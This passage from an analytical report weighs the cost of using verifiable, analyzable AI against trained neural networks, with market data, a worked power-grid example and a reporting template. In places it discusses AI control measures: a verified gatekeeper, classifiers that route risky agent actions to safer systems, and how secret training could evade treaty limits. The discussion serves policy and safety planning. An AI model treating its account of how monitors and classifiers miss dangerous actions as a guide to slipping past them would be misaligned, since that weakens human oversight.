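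The proofs behind the guarantee don't cover claims that a task has no solution, and the planner did not attempt three test tasks because they broke the assumptions of a proof. Pereira and colleagues didn't test a language model as a planner on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how far ahead the analyzable method is. It does show that progress in trained networks can strengthen their analyzable competitors.

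### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million machine-learning project could be read as an admission that the gap is widening. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, David Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. Applications for the project were about to close when he told colleagues he would probably not choose any of the applicants, and they agreed to stop the selection immediately.

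But the cancelled project would have produced trained networks too, so the decision is weak evidence about analyzable AI. It also reflects one funder's forecast.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 describes a toolkit for the verification work that ARIA kept. Large groups of AI agents would use it to write formal models, specifications and proofs. They would work in parallel on their own copies of a shared database, which would store a theorem only if its proof passed the checker. Until now, proving software correct has scaled poorly with the size of the software, and the programme is betting that AI agents will change that. The $17 heuristics and recent progress in verified code suggest that the bet is reasonable.

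The gap may not shrink even if proofs get cheaper. Ammann warns that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. Suppose the cost of verifying a line of code halves every year while the amount of new code triples. A fixed verification budget covers twice as much code each year, but the verified share of new code falls by a third. People still have to check the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann expects trust in the software to depend increasingly on them as the proofs grow.

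The programme has also lowered its political hopes. It originally planned to build consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified gatekeeper, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. Without such a rule, companies will mostly adopt verification where it adds little burden or gives them an advantage.

Tracking the cost of one fixed task over time would give better evidence than ARIA's decision. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. If researchers recorded the cost of building one each year, along with the cost of building an ordinary firewall of the same speed, the ratio would show whether the verified firewall is getting relatively cheaper.

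### When the cost of safety depends on capability

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed treating safety costs as a function of a technology's capability. At each level of capability, the safety tax is the spending needed to keep the risk acceptable, as a proportion of the spending on capability. Some problems have a cheap and lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials, which work in large buildings as well as small ones. Others, such as computer security, need new work with every advance. He expects many technologies to combine the two patterns, with the tax peaking while people search for solutions and then falling to a lower, permanent level. The tax is higher at each level of capability for someone who accepts less risk.

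The safety tax differs from the switching penalty because it covers what developers sacrifice to reach a given level of safety with any design. But the switching penalty may have a peak too, and a measurement taken before that peak would be a poor guide to how the penalty changes later.

Cotton-Barratt tentatively thinks the tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly or moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems have limited means of causing a global catastrophe, and he thinks that by the time much stronger ones arrive, AI researchers will probably have worked out most of the theory needed to keep them safe. If he is right, the tax on a design could be acceptable today, become too high just when people need the design most, and then become acceptable again.

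Automated research could change the gap very quickly in either direction. In the earlier example, efficiency improves tenfold a year for trained networks and twofold for analyzable systems, so G grows fivefold a year. If automation lets both sides make five years of progress in one year, G grows by 5⁵, or about 3,000 times, in that year. If only the analyzable side speeds up, its efficiency improves by 2⁵, or 32 times, while that of the networks improves 10 times, so G falls by about two thirds.

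Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate research on capabilities before research on safety, because capabilities are easier to measure. Proofs are an exception, because a proof checker gives a clear result within minutes or hours, and an AI agent can use that result to try again, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its heuristics. No comparable tool exists for checking whether a specification describes what people want. Automation will therefore probably narrow the gap on tasks that already have a good specification and widen it on the rest.

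A shortage of computation could slow progress on both neural networks and analyzable AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computation to use them. Even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would then achieve little until developers got more hardware. The shortage would hurt analyzable projects more than the leading companies, because the projects have much smaller budgets.

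### What a credible trend claim needs

To show that the gap changes with scale, evaluators have to train both designs at several budgets and tune each one separately. A wide range of budgets makes a small difference between the exponents much easier to distinguish from noise. If the exponents are 0.050 and 0.060, the ratio of the losses changes by 2.3% over a tenfold range and by about 7% over a thousandfold range. Evaluators should publish the uncertainty in the difference between the exponents, then check the fit against a larger run that was left out of it, as Chen and colleagues did.

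*Coupled Scaling* points out that a valid comparison must specify how data, computation and training time change along the chosen axis. If one design is trained on new text at every budget while the other is trained repeatedly on the same text, the difference between their slopes may come from the data.

To support a claim about how the gap changes over years, the test and scoring must stay the same, and both kinds of system need dated results. The analyzable system should be compared with a fixed neural network to see whether it is improving, and with the best network available at each date to see whether it is catching up. Reporting the score ratio, the error ratio and the lag together would show when a trend comes only from the test's ceiling, as in the invented series.

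The level of assurance also has to stay the same. If a planner starts solving more tasks because its developers no longer require it to find the shortest plan, they have traded assurance for performance, and the gap at the original level of assurance is as large as before.

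## Choosing the measure that fits the decision

A sound measurement can still be irrelevant to the decision. A compute-equivalent gap may be almost all that matters to a company designing its next model, but it is no use to a hospital pharmacy. The size of penalty that would change a decision also ranges from a few percent to a factor of a hundred.

### A laboratory choosing an architecture

A laboratory designing a commercial model needs to know whether customers would still buy it. The compute-equivalent gap, G, at the planned budget shows how much more the laboratory would have to spend to offer the same performance. Scores on the tasks its customers pay for show how much performance it would lose if it didn't spend more. An average over many benchmarks can hide a large gap on those tasks. Mozilla puts open models only 3% behind closed ones, but Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, mentions a demanding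 test of computer tasks on which the best open model scored 67.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, a shortfall of 19%. A laboratory that sells AI agents should give that shortfall more weight than the 3%.

Leike warns in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. This assumes that rivals start with roughly equal models and that business customers can easily switch suppliers.

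Market data suggest that customers are less sensitive than this. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and performed only about 10% better, but they had 80% of the usage. Some customers even chose a closed model that was worse and more expensive than an open one, perhaps because of trust, habit or the trouble of switching. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price rise would reduce use by a little over 10%, which is a harmful but hardly prohibitive loss.

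Not all of these findings favour analyzable AI. The open models had only a fifth of the usage despite being far cheaper, perhaps partly because they performed 10% worse. Price has also begun to matter more. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models, which cost 60–90% less, have had over 30% of the traffic every week since February, up from an average of 11% the year before.

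Customers may care most about whether a model is good enough. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, although many considered it the most advanced model on sale. But what counts as good enough varies. In *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Michigan Public, 2026), the head of a software start-up says that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his company spends two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes.

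Leike also treats 10% more computation as if it made a product 10% more expensive. Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek's gross margin on access to its models was 82.9%, so direct costs were about 17% of the price. If other companies have similar margins, using 10% more computation to run a model adds less than 2% to the price, and doubling it adds at most 17%. A laboratory could therefore probably accept twice the computation if customers valued the extra assurance, but 100 times as much would rule out almost any general product. Small penalties matter more in a long contest because, as Kokotajlo points out, minor differences in cost and performance then have time to outweigh luck.

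### When a hundredfold cost is acceptable

Leike would accept 10 or even 100 times the cost for AI that does alignment research, because this work doesn't compete for customers.

Leike considers a case where every new generation of models needs a fixed amount of research. In his example, the research normally costs 1% as much as developing the model, so making it ten times as expensive is tolerable. Making it a hundred times as expensive would double the total cost, so that is acceptable only if the research normally costs even less. Leike adds that the penalty mustn't grow much between generations, or it will compound.

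In the other case, a single discovery solves the problem for good, and all that matters is whether people can raise enough money in time. Suppose the discovery costs $100 million with ordinary networks and $10 billion with analyzable ones. A group that can raise $50 billion succeeds either way and just spends more because of the penalty, but a group that can raise only $5 billion fails because of it.

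Current prices support Leike's tolerance for large cost increases. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce known faults such as deception. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for its experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At ten times the cost, an agent would still be much cheaper than a person. At a hundred times, it would cost $400 an hour and would have to achieve nearly three times as much as a person to be as good value. An earlier experiment by Anthropic cost about $18,000, and a hundred times that, $1.8 million, would still be a small sum for such a company.

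Spending more money can't always prevent delays. In Anthropic's experiment, nine agents worked for five days. If analyzable agents needed 100 times more computation and the company couldn't get more chips, the same work would take 500 days. Leike accepts that delay still matters, because alignment research has to keep up with the models.

Both experiments also used problems that a computer can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks where human approval doesn't show that an answer is right, so systematic errors can go unnoticed. Assurance would be most valuable on those tasks, but nobody can formally specify them. A laboratory that wants to use analyzable AI for alignment research should therefore look at coverage before cost.

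### Paying for assurance only where the risk is

A laboratory can use more than one design. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a blog post, proposes reserving expensive, safer agents for the small share of tasks (under 1%) that carry catastrophic risk. If a share f of the work costs k times as much, the total cost rises by a fraction f × (k − 1). For example, if 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the total rises by 0.001 × 99, or about 10%.

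This works only if people can identify the dangerous tasks and isolate them. Some are fairly obvious, such as developing a frontier model or moving a large company's main database. A company can also redesign its processes so that all the critical work passes through a few places. Most companies already let only a few trusted employees use the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request.

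The 10% figure is sensitive to errors in sorting the actions. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the dangerous actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 1.1% of all actions then go to the expensive system, so the total cost rises by 108% instead of 10%, and the classifier still misses one dangerous action in 20. The dangerous share should also be measured as a share of computation, because a dangerous action that takes ten times as much computation as an average one adds ten times as much to the total cost.

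Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about how common risky actions are. Claude classified nearly a million actions by AI agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Handling all of these at 100 times the cost would raise the total cost by 79%. Most of them can't be catastrophic, since the category includes emailing a customer, so the share that needs the expensive system may be far smaller. But Anthropic could only assess each action in isolation, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that look harmless individually.

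Risk may also be spread too widely to isolate, though the post calls this unlikely. A reader of Leike's *Alignment is not solved* argues that this is true of automated research, because an agent that writes code makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, any of which could introduce a subtle error. The objection is fairly convincing for research but much weaker for payments or database changes, where a company can force every critical action through one gate.

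A laboratory that spends 100 times more also needs a system that can do the task. Today's weight-sparse models handle short pieces of Python, but they could not manage the training of a frontier model, however much a laboratory spent on running them.

### A research funder

A funder needs to know how much the gap would shrink for each extra million spent. Comparing matched pairs at several budgets, and repeating the comparison as the design improves, comes closest to measuring this. Today's gap to the best commercial model is a poor guide because it includes the effects of other companies' data and engineering. A design whose G falls from 100 to 10 after a $10 million project is a better investment than one with a G of 3 that nobody can reduce.

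The funder also has to ask what would happen without its money, as ARIA did when it cancelled work that the leading companies were about to do anyway. Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the design. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had deployed one in production, and the firm that ran the survey blamed missing infrastructure as well as quality. A funder who found the same pattern in analyzable AI might do more good by paying for tools.

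### A regulator considering a requirement

A rule that binds every competitor changes which penalty matters. Suppose two companies each have 100 customers who pay $1 million a year, and switching to analyzable AI makes the service worth 10% less. If one company switches alone and loses half its customers, its revenue falls from $100 million to $45 million. If both have to switch, each earns $90 million and neither is at a disadvantage, but more output is lost. Customers lose $20 million of value a year under the rule, compared with $5 million when one company switches alone and half its customers move to the other.

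The loss to a company that switches alone is therefore a misleading measure of the burden of a rule, although companies will often quote it. That loss does explain why they resist acting first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had previously presented some of them as unilateral commitments. Anthropic now promises that if it clearly leads, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

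A regulator should look at coverage and at deployable value, counting everyone's costs. If AI adds $10 billion a year to an industry and a rule would remove a fifth of that, the rule has to prevent more than $2 billion of expected harm a year to be worthwhile. Lowering the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points would break even. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so a regulator has good reason to start with tasks that analyzable systems already cover, where the lost output is small.

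### A buyer in a safety-critical industry

If the law allows the system, a buyer needs to know its deployable value at the buyer's own cost of error. The decision changes when that cost crosses the break-even error cost. Leaderboard scores are misleading here because they treat a dangerous answer and a refusal alike. G is also misleading because the buyer pays for training only through the price.

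### Governments negotiating a joint limit

Governments that agree to use only analyzable AI for some purpose all give up output, so coverage measures most of their loss. They also need to know whether analyzable systems could be ready in the time an agreement allows. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation would allow ten years for safety work, while US government backing would allow one to three years and a leading company's own head start two to nine months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* similarly assumes that the leader in its scenario is 1–12 months ahead. A two-year lag would therefore be too long for a company acting alone but easily acceptable under a treaty.

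Whether the agreement can survive cheating also depends on G. If G is 100, a country that secretly trains an ordinary network can match the permitted systems with a hundredth of the computation, and inspectors would struggle to find such a small data centre. If G is 2, the country still needs half the computation, so it gains less by cheating and has more to hide. Market share is a misleading measure in these talks, because a common limit removes the competition that determines it.

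| Decision-maker | Question | Most useful measure | Misleading measure | Penalty that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Will customers still buy it? | G at the planned budget, and scores on paid tasks | Average benchmark ratio | Roughly a factor of 2 for products, 10 to 100 for safety research |
| Research funder | Will money narrow the gap? | Change in the gap per million spent | Gap to the best commercial model | Any gap that spending can't reduce |
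| Regulator | What does the public lose and gain? | Coverage, and deployable value at everyone's costs | One company's loss from switching alone | Lost output greater than the harm prevented |
| Safety-critical buyer | Which system is worth more here? | Deployable value at the buyer's error cost | Leaderboard score | Error cost below break-even |
| Governments | Can all sides afford the limit and keep to it? | Coverage, lag and G | Market share | Lag longer than the agreement lasts, or G so large that cheating is easy to hide |

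The numbers in the last column are rough judgements, and the laboratory's depend heavily on its margins.

### One decision worked through

Suppose an electricity company plans 10,000 maintenance jobs a year. Each plan lists the switches to open so that a crew can work on a dead line without overloading other lines. A good plan saves $300 of an engineer's work, and a bad plan that nobody notices causes $100,000 of harm on average.

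The company can buy a trained network that writes a good plan for 94% of jobs. An engineer would check every plan for $150 and miss one in 50 of the bad ones. The alternative is a hybrid system in which the same network keeps proposing plans until a checker can prove one safe. It works only for the 70% of jobs that involve well-documented equipment, and it certifies a good plan for 95% of those, or 66.5% of all jobs. Engineers plan the rest by hand, as they do now. Because the company's records contain mistakes, 0.02% of jobs still end in a dangerous plan. The formal model of the grid costs $3 million to build and lasts five years.

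| Measure | Result for the hybrid system | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score ratio, all jobs | 0.71 | Large penalty |
| Score ratio, documented equipment | 1.01 | No penalty |
| Computation per attempted job | 25 times more ($10 against $0.40) | Prohibitive penalty |
| Lag | 20 months at 66.5% of jobs, more than 6 months at 94% | Wait |
| Coverage | 70% | Switch for part of the work |
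| Deployable value per job | $112.50, against $11.60 for the checked network | Switch |

The deployable values come from the following sums, averaged over all 10,000 jobs:

| Per job | Checked network | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved | $282.00 | $199.50 |
| Harm from unnoticed errors | −$120.00 | −$20.00 |
| Checking by engineers | −$150.00 | $0 |
| Computation | −$0.40 | −$7.00 |
| Formal model | $0 | −$60.00 |
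| Net value | $11.60 | $112.50 |

The measures conflict because each leaves out something that matters to this buyer. The factor of 25 amounts to less than $10 on a job worth $300. The ratio of 0.71 counts every refusal as a failure, although a refusal only returns the job to an engineer. The ratio of 1.01 leaves out 30% of the work. The lag matters little to a company that needs a system now and can upgrade later.

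The company should buy the hybrid system for the documented equipment, but it should examine three assumptions more closely. With fewer than about 3,700 jobs a year, the formal model would cost too much per job, and the checked network would be the better choice. If a bad plan did less than about $2,500 of harm, the network would be worth more without checking. The hybrid is better than the checked network only while dangerous plans stay below about 0.12% of jobs. Testing could establish that rate with a trial of about 2,500 jobs, or three months' work, in which no dangerous plan occurred.

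Others could reach different decisions from the same figures. A company selling cheap, general planning software might reject the design because it needs more computation. A regulator could require proofs for documented equipment and leave the other jobs to engineers.

### A reporting template

A report on the switching penalty should fit on one page, with a range for every estimate and a reason for every blank.

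| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Date | When the evaluators ran the tests, and the release date of each system |
| Decision | Who will use the result, and for what |
| Systems | Names and versions, what they share in data, budget and tuning, and whether the analyzable one is a hybrid |
| Assurance | What each side can show, by what method, under which assumptions |
| Tasks | How the evaluators chose them, and how they scored refusals |
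| Scores | Both raw scores with sampling error, the score ratio and the error ratio |
| Computation | G for training and the extra computation in use, with the range of budgets tested |
| Lag | Months at several performance levels, with "more than" where analyzable AI has not reached the level |
| Coverage | Share of tasks by value, separately for whole tasks and for safety limits |
| Deployable value | Value at low, middle and high error costs, and the break-even cost |
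| Trend | Change since the last measurement with the same test and assurance, or "unknown" |
| Strict result | The same measures if hybrids don't count as analyzable |
| Interests | Who paid for the measurement, and what they sell or advocate |
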